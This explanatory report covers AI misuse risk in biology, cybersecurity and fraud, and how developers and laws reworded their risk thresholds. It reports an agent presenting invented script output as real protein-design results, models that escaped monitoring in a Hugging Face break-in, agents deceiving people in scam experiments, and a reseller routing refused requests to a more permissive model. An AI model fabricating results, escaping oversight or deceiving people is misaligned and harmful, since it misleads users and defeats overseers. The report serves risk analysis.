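On 17 July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It was the first product the company had put in that class. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and called the decision precautionary.

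Earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and ChatGPT agent was slightly more capable. OpenAI argued that each recent gain might look minor by itself, but that together such gains could take a model past the threshold. This reasoning helps a company avoid overlooking a cumulative increase, which can happen when it compares each model only with the one before it.

OpenAI's results were mixed, so the decision was a judgement call. On 108 questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, the agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors, though even GPT-4o had beaten the human average of 40%.

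The company also ran a trial with contractors who had scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They took two one-hour quizzes about known biological threats, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one topic the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large effect and found none. But the contractors used a pre-release version, apparently with its safeguards working, so the result is only weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

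OpenAI's choice of the higher classification seems right, even though a negative result like that might have justified a lower one. If OpenAI was too cautious, some biologists got unhelpful answers, which is a much less serious mistake than releasing a dangerous model with weak protections. Barak said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards.

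The classification is less informative about chemistry. OpenAI focused on biological tests because it considered biological threats potentially more severe, and it used the results as indicators for both fields.

### What the outside testers found

Eight people from SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of the agent for OpenAI. They found it better than o3 on tasks that depended heavily on finding and combining sources, and about as good on other tasks. The clearest gain was on the hard literature questions described earlier. The agent could also handle several parts of a complicated request in a single run, from background reading to practical help, with less steering than earlier models had needed.

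Its record on tasks that required action was uneven:

- **Designing DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique.** The agent got a perfect score in nearly every run.
- **A computer exercise in acquiring a pathogen.** It partly succeeded, and got past an error that usually stopped earlier models.
- **Using a specialised protein-design program.** It couldn't install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results.

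The third result is the most useful for a threat model. An operator who understood protein design might have spotted the invented results, but a novice would probably have taken them to the next stage. A made-up design could waste months of laboratory work before anyone noticed, whereas a made-up password in a computer crime fails within seconds.

SecureBio's results also depended on how the product behaved at the time. During some of the tests, the agent apparently began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching and running code at length. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's. The drop may have been due more to the scaffold than to the model's knowledge of biology.

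OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its advice as close to a specialist's, but thought it was weaker at the agentic tasks that were new to the product in mid-2025, such as operating design tools, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches.

The experts expected the largest gains to go to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and could judge what the agent told them. A beginner would still need practical skill. The agent also got details wrong in ways that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts worried about a resourceful novice who kept going anyway.

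### Agents with biological software

Newer agents are much better at the digital work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks: designing DNA fragments, writing the program for a laboratory robot, and a more sensitive design problem. It compared them with experienced biologists who could also program and who had up to five hours per task, without AI. Every model beat the median expert on all three tasks.

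The experts averaged 33% on designing fragments, while Claude Opus 4.6 got everything right in all ten runs. The experts averaged 20% on programming the robot, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made no mistakes. The models did worst on the sensitive task, which had no published method to follow.

The human scores are an imperfect baseline because only 9 to 13 people attempted each task, and many lost marks for programming errors as well as biological ones. The comparison shows that agents are very good at a combination of skills that few people have, but not that they understand biology better than biologists do.

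Liu and colleagues then tested the robot task in a real laboratory, with a robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between containers. A 2025 model, o4-mini-high, looked at photographs of the robot's work surface, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. A human assistant told the model where the materials were and passed on any error messages. The robot joined harmless pieces of DNA correctly in all three experiments.

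This is execution uplift at a physical step, which the chatbot version of the threat model left entirely to people. The result is small, though. The assistant used a commercial kit with the manufacturer's instructions, and the three successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a method that works only half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight.

Agents are less dependable with software made for designing or analysing biological molecules. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models for RAND. Many scored around 80% when asked which program performed a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose one for a realistic project. Most could operate two such programs, but not consistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised.

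Giving the agents more biological information didn't reliably help. Lee and colleagues conclude that even an operator with deep knowledge of biology may not be able to predict what an agent needs to be told. An expert therefore may not be able to simply supply the judgement and leave the computer work to the agent.

Researchers at Duke University found a similar gap on harmless work. *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* tests agents on 76 tasks, such as designing antibodies and enzymes. The Romero Lab, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best agents outscored a fixed automatic procedure (54.5) but not a human expert (61.7). Guidance on the workflow made the agents' choice of tools more like the expert's, but didn't make them check their designs more thoroughly. The leading agents used DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5, which are no longer the best models,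 so the gap may have narrowed.

Agents may also help people modify biological software. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* how a coding agent helped an engineer with no background in biology weaken a safeguard in an openly available biological model. They think the result adds little risk today because better models are already public, but they worry that safeguards which rely on such work being difficult won't last.

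Righetti and colleagues add that data may limit new biological models more than programming does. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train in 2021, while the database behind it cost about $12 billion and took decades of scientific work to build. Developing a model can therefore depend on years of laboratory work, even if the process looks wholly digital.

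### Biological cases in Anthropic's report

By September 2026, Anthropic was in much the same position OpenAI had been in a year earlier. Tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic said that for its latest models the evidence was "no longer certain", so as a precaution it had restricted a wide range of biological questions on the most capable ones.

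The same report describes five cases of possible biological misuse, which Anthropic believes are the first that any private company has published. All five users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. What it saw Claude do was desk work:

| Case | What the user wanted from Claude | How far Claude helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for research on enhancing a virus, planned at a military institute | Classifiers blocked the original request, but Claude later edited related research documents |
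| 2 | Planning and data analysis for experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Only Anthropic's weakest models helped, mostly with clerical work |
| 3 | A grant application on how a family of viruses evades immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
| 4 | A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them | Largely unimpeded |
| 5 | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports about it | Largely unimpeded |

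Unlike the novice in the 2023 threat model, these users had training, colleagues and, in some cases, probably access to the viruses. Laboratory work is much less of an obstacle for them, and a model that saves them weeks of writing and analysis lets them do more research. OpenAI's 2025 threat model had included expert users as a second pathway, after novices, while all the users in Anthropic's cases were experts.

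The cases also show that a request may reveal little about the user's purpose. The research in case 3 could help someone weaken a virus or preserve what makes it dangerous. In case 5, the user told Claude to keep the descriptions of the molecules vague in official reports. Anthropic had built its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, so they did not stop cases 4 and 5, which concerned new compounds that might become medicines.

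Blocking one model didn't necessarily end the work either. In case 1, the request came through a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer set it up to pass sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the operator returned within days.

The five cases are not a representative sample of biological misuse. The users had hidden their location, or used a reseller that did, to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, which made them more likely to attract attention than a domestic user with an ordinary account. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic regards the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want these models for work that could be misused,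 but says they don't show an imminent threat.

### Ordering laboratory work

Someone without a laboratory can pay others to do some of the physical work. DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order, contract research organisations run experiments, and cloud laboratories let customers send instructions to automated equipment over the internet. OpenAI named all three among the developments that could change its threat model.

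An agent can do much of a buyer's paperwork. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude, along with browser agents, to compare prices, draft tender documents and write to suppliers. The emails concealed who would receive the goods, which had both civilian and military uses. Buying biological materials would involve similar office work, though this case involved none. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to catch because each request looks mundane.

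When an agent orders laboratory work, a company still has to carry out the physical step, and that company can refuse. The operator's own skill therefore matters less, and the supplier's checks matter more.

Suppliers can check orders and customers' identities. Many DNA synthesis companies compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls this screening uneven across the industry and predicts that the lists will miss AI-generated designs over time. It recommends also judging sequences by what they do. The Frontier Model Forum reports that in more recent tests, upgraded screening tools detected some sequences that AI had reworked, though the tools will need continual updating.

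Righetti and colleagues argue that screening and the oversight of cloud laboratories should hold up better against agents than digital safeguards do. This is persuasive because an operator whose model refuses a request can try another model, but can't control another company's checks. However, companies have to have these checks in place, and each company's checks cover only its own orders. The Forum cites a June 2026 open letter in support of mandatory DNA screening and record-keeping.

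Customer checks are a separate protection that matters most when an order looks harmless. An agent can write a convincing application, but it can't provide a real employer, suitable premises or a history of published research. A supplier should stop most novices if it verifies these things, but may not if it only asks for them. In OpenAI's 2023 chemistry test, the supplier required an institutional address, and the parcel still reached the tester's home.

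Customer checks would do much less about the scientists in Anthropic's cases. Some of them probably have the credentials a supplier would look for, because they work at research institutes, so a check for impostors wouldn't flag them. Governments have other tools for that problem, such as export controls.

There is little public evidence on how far an agent can get with such orders. ChatGPT agent partly succeeded in SecureBio's acquisition exercise, but the exercise took place entirely on a computer. Someone also still has to receive what the services supply and do the remaining work.

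### How much hands-on skill still matters

Experts disagree about how important *tacit knowledge* is, meaning the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that it is important in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She points out that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would make biological weapons easy to build. In her view, the main obstacles have been skill, teamwork and fitting the stages together, rather than access to technology.

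Her best example is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and another facility had to produce. The second facility had detailed protocols and samples but still needed five years to succeed. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three years of experiments.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that no individual can hold all the knowledge involved, because some of it is shared across a team and lost when the team breaks up. A novice can't tell when an AI system's instructions are wrong, and even correct instructions don't provide the manual skill that comes from practice. She criticises threat assessments for stopping at the design of a biological agent, even though production, stabilisation and dissemination each require different skills.

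Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks, which may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also examine past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses, which bear on whether the necessary skill can be put into words.

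Neither historical example is an easy guide to what a small group with an AI agent could do. The Soviet facility was trying to produce a weapon for a state, whereas a terrorist might settle for something far smaller and cruder. The Norwegian worked with chemicals, which don't have to be kept alive, and his case is well known because he succeeded. It shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult laboratory work alone, but not how many others tried and failed.

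The experimental evidence is mixed. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to AI made novices no more likely to finish the core tasks, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. But every model OpenAI tested on multiple-choice questions meant to capture tacit knowledge and troubleshooting outscored a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably reply that knowledge a multiple-choice question can capture isn't tacit in the sense that matters.

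Laboratory robots complicate the argument because they can measure liquids accurately without a technician's manual skill. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a model wrote programs that did part of what a technician learns by repetition. But the model succeeded partly because the robot's software reported each mistake in the program, and the model could usually correct it in one try. A failed culture produces no error message and may have a dozen possible causes. Working out which one is responsible is a large part of the skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

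## How thresholds in developers' frameworks and laws were reworded

OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology under a *help threshold*, which concerns how much a model helps novices. Other thresholds are *action thresholds*, which concern what a model can do by itself. This distinction roughly matches the one between information and execution uplift, although a model can also help a novice by doing the work.

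Although chatbots came before agents, the published wording mostly doesn't show developers starting with help thresholds in 2023 and adding action thresholds later.

### OpenAI's first thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with protections in place, and would stop developing one that still scored critical.

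| Level in 2023 | Cybersecurity | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Help: makes operators much more productive, for example by more than halving the time a key task takes | Help: makes existing experts better able to create a known threat |
| High | Action: develops valuable exploits against well-protected targets, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | Help: enables an expert to develop a new threat, or someone with basic training to create one |
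| Critical | Action: finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack from a goal alone | Help: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone to create a known one. Action: completes the whole production cycle when connected to equipment |

OpenAI's thresholds covered actions by AI systems from the start. The weapons thresholds included them only at the top level, as a distant possibility, while the computer crime thresholds included them from one level lower, High, which was enough to block a release.

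OpenAI (2023) also made much of the case for worrying about agents, though most people still used AI through a chat window when it was written. It argued that a model that could carry out an operation from start to finish would increase the quality or quantity of professional attacks, and that one that automated weapons production would allow attacks on an unprecedented scale. It added that autonomy would let people run misuse at scale, adapt it to changing conditions and resist attempts to shut it down.

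OpenAI called these levels speculative, and some of them now look dated. Its examples of medium autonomy included starting a rented server and completing a job on Fiverr, a freelance work site. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agent Operator started a rented server in 60% of attempts.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

In the second version, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels and reworded the two that remained.

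| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Exploits against "hardened" targets, or a whole operation from a detailed strategy, without human intervention | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Exploits for unknown flaws in all software projects, or a new strategy carried out from a goal alone | Exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems, or a new strategy carried out from a goal alone |
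| Biology and chemistry, High | An expert can develop a new threat, or someone with basic training can create one | Someone with a basic technical background can create a known threat |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Help for an expert or for anyone at all, or a full production cycle without human intervention | Help for an expert, or a full production cycle without human intervention |

The computer crime thresholds still covered action at the same two levels, but the conditions became easier to meet. At High, targets no longer had to be so well protected, and exploits no longer had to be especially valuable. An agent that could break into one decently run company after another would now probably count, so the threshold is much closer to data extortion.

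The change at Critical matters more. One half of the 2023 threshold was nearly unreachable, because no model could plausibly find exploits for every piece of software in the world. The new wording, "many" critical systems, is still demanding, but a model could meet it. OpenAI still uses the phrase "all software" in its explanation of the risk, although it no longer matches the threshold.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, argues that the new High threshold depends too much on automation, because AI might help human attackers enormously before it could automate their work. Read literally, the threshold could cover that case, since automation is only one of the ways a model might remove a bottleneck. But OpenAI names no other way, and it had just deleted the only cyber level that measured how productive a model made its operator. A model that lets a gang extort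 three times as many companies, but still needs a person to do part of every step, is therefore hard to classify.

OpenAI's biology thresholds changed less. The clause about a model connected to equipment stayed at Critical, almost word for word, and High was still defined by the help a model gives people. This is reasonable given how much of the work is physical. OpenAI did drop its earlier explanation that automation could allow attacks on a massive scale.

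In 2023 OpenAI graded models on general autonomy, and a high grade could block a release. In 2025, three months before it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI split up this category. Of its parts, only AI self-improvement kept formal thresholds. OpenAI moved "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions such as a complete cyberattack without human direction, deceiving people if necessary, to a list of topics for further research. It explained that its account of the risk was not yet mature enough.

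So an action threshold became weaker just as agents arrived, the opposite of what the simple story predicts. (OpenAI also removed persuasion, which a later section takes up.)

Fifteen months before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI added a warning about models acting without a malicious user. It said that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI therefore required protection against misalignment before models at the High cyber level could be used on a large scale inside the company.

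### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, also had both kinds of threshold, one for catastrophic misuse and one for models that showed low-level autonomous capabilities. The autonomy clause was mainly about a model escaping human control, for instance by copying itself to other computers, and had little to do with criminals using agents.

In October 2024 Anthropic made its weapons and autonomy thresholds more specific. The weapons threshold now covered significant help for people with a basic technical background, and the autonomy threshold covered AI research. Anthropic set no formal threshold for computer crime, but listed it as a capability to investigate, without tying it to a fixed set of safeguards.

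That entry covered a model able to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive cyberattacks. Anthropic avoided choosing between a model that helps an attacker ("enhance") and one that acts itself ("automate"). One of the entry's examples, running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect, fairly describes what the GTG-1002 spies attempted with Claude in September 2025. But spies usually want to copy files without damaging anything, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would have called that "destructive".

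Of the three companies, Google DeepMind began with the clearest separation between assistance and autonomy. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had one cyber level for enabling an amateur to carry out severe attacks and another for fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. By January 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), there was a single level, which a model reached if it gave enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The Forum listed only the kinds of threshold on which its members broadly agreed, but these included autonomous attack, so it would presumably have listed a separate autonomy level if Google DeepMind still had one.

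Google DeepMind merged its action threshold into a broader one while agents were improving. This doesn't necessarily weaken protection, because expected harm covers both kinds of uplift. The broader threshold is harder to test, though. An evaluator can put an agent on a cyber range and see whether it gets in, but estimating expected harm also requires judging how many people would use the agent, how often, and against whom.

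### Six companies' cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum describes an emerging consensus around two cyber thresholds, which it calls "non-expert uplift" and "autonomous cyberattack". The consensus looks looser once one sorts its members' wording:

| Company | What the model can do (January 2026) | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Help, partly through automation |
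| Anthropic | Enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | Either |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Help, as worded |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company automatically, or find and exploit critical unknown flaws automatically | Action |
| Microsoft | Help attackers of low to medium skill cause serious disruption and, at the top level, help unskilled attackers exploit major flaws or experts attack well-protected targets in new ways | Help |
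| OpenAI | Automate whole operations and, at the top level, do so against harder targets with only a goal | Action |

Only Meta and OpenAI have thresholds that a model would clearly meet by carrying out an attack on its own. The Forum's statement that most frameworks cover largely automated attacks is correct if one also counts the frameworks of Amazon and Anthropic, which mention automation as well as help for human attackers.

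The wording matters most in borderline cases. An agent that can break into a well-run company by itself meets Meta's threshold, and it would usually meet Microsoft's too, because an unskilled person could start it. A model that can't do this but can coach an amateur through the same break-in would count under Microsoft's wording, but not clearly under Meta's. A company that relies only on action thresholds may therefore overlook more risks than one whose thresholds are based on how much a model helps people.

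Microsoft's framework also covers skilled attackers, whom other frameworks generally neglect. Its top level includes a model that enables a well-resourced expert to use new strategies against hardened targets.

Both kinds of wording leave a lot to judgement. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Companies agree only to a limited extent on which security practices make a target well protected, so action thresholds are less precise than they sound.

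The phrase "without human intervention" is also hard to apply. In the GTG-1002 campaign, a person spent a few minutes approving work that had taken Claude hours. Read literally, the phrase would exclude that attack. But a threshold concerns what a model *can* do, so an evaluator should remove the approval step and test whether the attack still succeeds.

### OpenAI's cyber designations, from High to Critical

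OpenAI did not change the wording of its cyber thresholds after April 2025, but its models came much closer to meeting them. It judged o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the April 2025 version, to be below High in every area. By 10 December 2025, it was assuming that new models could reach High (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg).

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It again presented the decision as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September Astra became the first model OpenAI had designated Critical.

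OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits.
- Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. They were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model at the High level, and used much less text to do it.
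- During that test, Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.
- In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI describes successes against one browser, one operating system and a component of a browser. These are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in difficult targets, but with so few examples they are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems. OpenAI does not report how many other systems the experts tried or how much they steered the model.

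OpenAI also used slightly looser wording than the threshold when it explained the decision. The threshold requires a model to work "without human intervention", but OpenAI said Astra could work without a person "guiding each step". A model that needs an operator to step in twice during a long attack meets the second description but not the first.

Most of this evidence concerns getting into a system, one of the six steps in data extortion. OpenAI did not describe Astra planning and completing a whole attack when given only a goal, but it didn't need to, because meeting either half of the threshold is enough.

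The designation still seems right because, as with the biological designation in 2025, wrongly calling a model dangerous does less harm than wrongly calling it safe. But the rewording helped make it possible. Under the 2023 text, Astra would have had to produce exploits for all software or meet the second half of the threshold, for which OpenAI published much less evidence.

OpenAI's commitment at this level was also open to interpretation. Under the April 2025 version, it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued smaller-scale work that did. On 28 August it resumed a large training run, previously on hold, for future versions of Astra, and on 3 September it released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the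 company had broadly deployed.

One can call this a partial halt followed by adequate safeguards, or no halt at all. OpenAI set the standard and decided when it had met it, but it published its reasoning, so outsiders can argue about that decision.

The Hugging Face break-in also showed that a threshold triggers protection only if the developer recognises the capability before the model uses it. Astra was the first model to be designated Critical and was not involved, so the models that broke in had never received that designation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

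### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework because it needed a broader approach. Constantin called this a rewrite and reported OpenAI's view that the framework, which dated mostly from 2023, no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI gave no new thresholds and no publication date for the revised framework.

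OpenAI apparently had not published the new version of its framework by late November. It still used the existing thresholds when it released Astra, and it posted no new framework on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. This fits the move from answering to acting, because an agent can break into another company while its developer is still testing it, whereas a chatbot that nobody outside the company can use has few ways to cause harm.

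OpenAI also has a practical reason to rewrite the thresholds, since Critical is the highest level on the scale. It has since held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If the successor is much better at hacking than Astra, the current scale can't show the difference.

In late November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold in a series. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

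A threshold of that sort would resemble a limit on the computing power used in training, and would not refer to the help a model gives or the actions it takes. The Frontier Model Forum considers training compute easy to measure but an unreliable guide to risk. Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different dangers if one had a terminal and an internet connection. But the proposal was mainly about keeping control of superintelligent systems, so it might supplement misuse thresholds without replacing them.

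### California's SB 53

California's legislature put help and action into separate clauses of one definition. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

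1. It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore uses a help threshold for weapons and an action threshold for computer crime. This sensibly reflects how the two dangers differ, but it leaves a gap, because the case for calling a computer crime an AI catastrophe weakens as the criminal supervises the agent more closely. Suppose a gang uses an agent to shut down a payments network and causes $5 billion in losses. If the gang starts the agent and leaves it to run unsupervised, the attack fits the second clause. If a gang member approves every stage, as the GTG-1002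 operators did, a court might find that there was meaningful oversight. The attack would then fall outside both clauses, since the first covers only the listed kinds of weapons.

The SB 53 clause is aimed at models acting with nobody in charge. Ordinary criminal law already applies to a gang that supervises a model's attack, but SB 53 regulates what developers prepare for. A developer that followed only this definition could leave out supervised attacks, which make up most of the documented cases.

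The limit to a single incident has a similar effect. If an agent extorts $500,000 from each of 3,000 companies, the total is $1.5 billion, but it may count only if the extortions are treated as one incident.

The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. This is the search-engine argument again. The exception covers only what a model tells people, so a developer cannot use it to excuse a model's actions.

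OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, uses lower damage figures than its own Preparedness Framework. The latter defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. (It mentions only deaths where the statute also counts serious injuries, so an incident that killed 40 people and badly injured 30 would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's.)

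OpenAI put the wording about murder, assault, extortion and theft under "loss of control". That category fits an agent that misbehaves against its user's wishes much better than one that commits extortion on its user's instructions.

### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its description of cyber offence covers both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the impact of attacks, for instance by automating the search for flaws or scaling up operations. Unlike under SB 53, an attack can count whether or not a person supervised it.

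The Code also lists sources of risk for developers to consider. Some are abilities of the model, such as autonomy, long-range planning and tool use, including computer use. Others depend on how the developer or user sets the model up: which tools it can access, how much computing power it has, how many copies can run at once and how much human oversight there is. This list comes closer than any of the company thresholds to describing an agent as a model plus a scaffold.

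The list sets no limit on how much autonomy or tool access a model may have. Companies set their own levels, and OpenAI has three for cyber offence. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold. Tier 2 covers a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks, including by automating whole operations. Tier 2 describes agent misuse better than the Preparedness Framework's High threshold does, because it specifies who benefits and includes cases where the model does the work for them.

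Tier 1, the lowest tier, covers models that give material technical help to active operations using known methods. OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. The criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations ran a campaign of this kind, so a model could assist a good deal of real extortion and still be in Tier 1 under these definitions.

Under the Code, developers who use tiers should have at least one that the model has not yet reached. Astra's Critical designation appears to put it in Tier 3, OpenAI's highest cyber tier, so OpenAI presumably needs a fourth.

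## Whether fraud, scams and harassment belong in frontier threat models

Developers' thresholds mostly cover weapons, computer crime and AI research. OpenAI has no threshold for fraud or harassment, though both already harm far more people than AI-assisted weapons do. Leaving them out made sense when a chatbot could only improve a scammer's English, but it is harder to defend now that an agent can talk to victims on the scammer's behalf. Still, the case for leaving fraud out is better than it looks.

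### What an agent adds

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends someone online, gains their trust over weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides the scam into three stages. In the "hook", scammers message large numbers of people and drop those who have little money or too many doubts. In the "line", they build trust through daily conversation. In the "sinker", they take the money.

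Agents suit the first two stages, finding targets and building trust. Finding targets means reading profiles, sending opening messages and sorting the replies, which a browsing agent can do continuously. Building trust takes much longer. A person can keep up only a few dozen such conversations at once, while a system of agents with long-term memory can keep up thousands and remember personal details about each victim.

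Phone calls are harder to automate, but researchers have done it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, which connects a language model to a synthetic voice and a phone line. In controlled experiments, it got sensitive information out of people at substantial rates. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists unconvincing personas, delays in replying, and difficulty getting access to phone lines and messaging accounts as the remaining obstacles for such systems.

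Agents help scammers least with moving money, because the victim usually sends it. Someone still has to launder the money, and scam organisations leave that to senior staff.

Harassment needs no financial steps. A harasser wants to keep reaching one person, and an agent can keep posting insults and reporting the victim's accounts long after a human would have lost interest or needed sleep.

### Experiments on automated scams

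Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could carry out the trust-building stage of a scam. Volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both partners were people, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent broke its messages into short bursts, added typos, waited before replying and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

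Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) did what the agent asked and four (18%) did what the human asked. The participants also trusted the agent more and sent it most of their messages. One called the conversations "almost addictive".

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may account for some of the gap. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trial is therefore good evidence that an agent can pass as a person for a week, but weak evidence that it would outperform a professional scammer.

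An agent can also work through the apps on a phone. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models 50 harmful tasks each on real phones. The models completed 68.8% of them on average. In one task, GPT-5.4 posted a scam advertisement for concert tickets, read a target's profile and past posts, and sent that person a tailored message. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model that anyone can download, completed 39 of the 50 tasks and took 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 for a person.

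The 68.8% measures how often the actions in the app were carried out, not how often anyone was persuaded to pay. It also isn't specific to fraud, because Sun and colleagues defined misuse as anything that broke one of six laws and regulations, apparently Chinese ones. Their full set of tasks therefore includes spreading rumours and showing off wealth to provoke envy.

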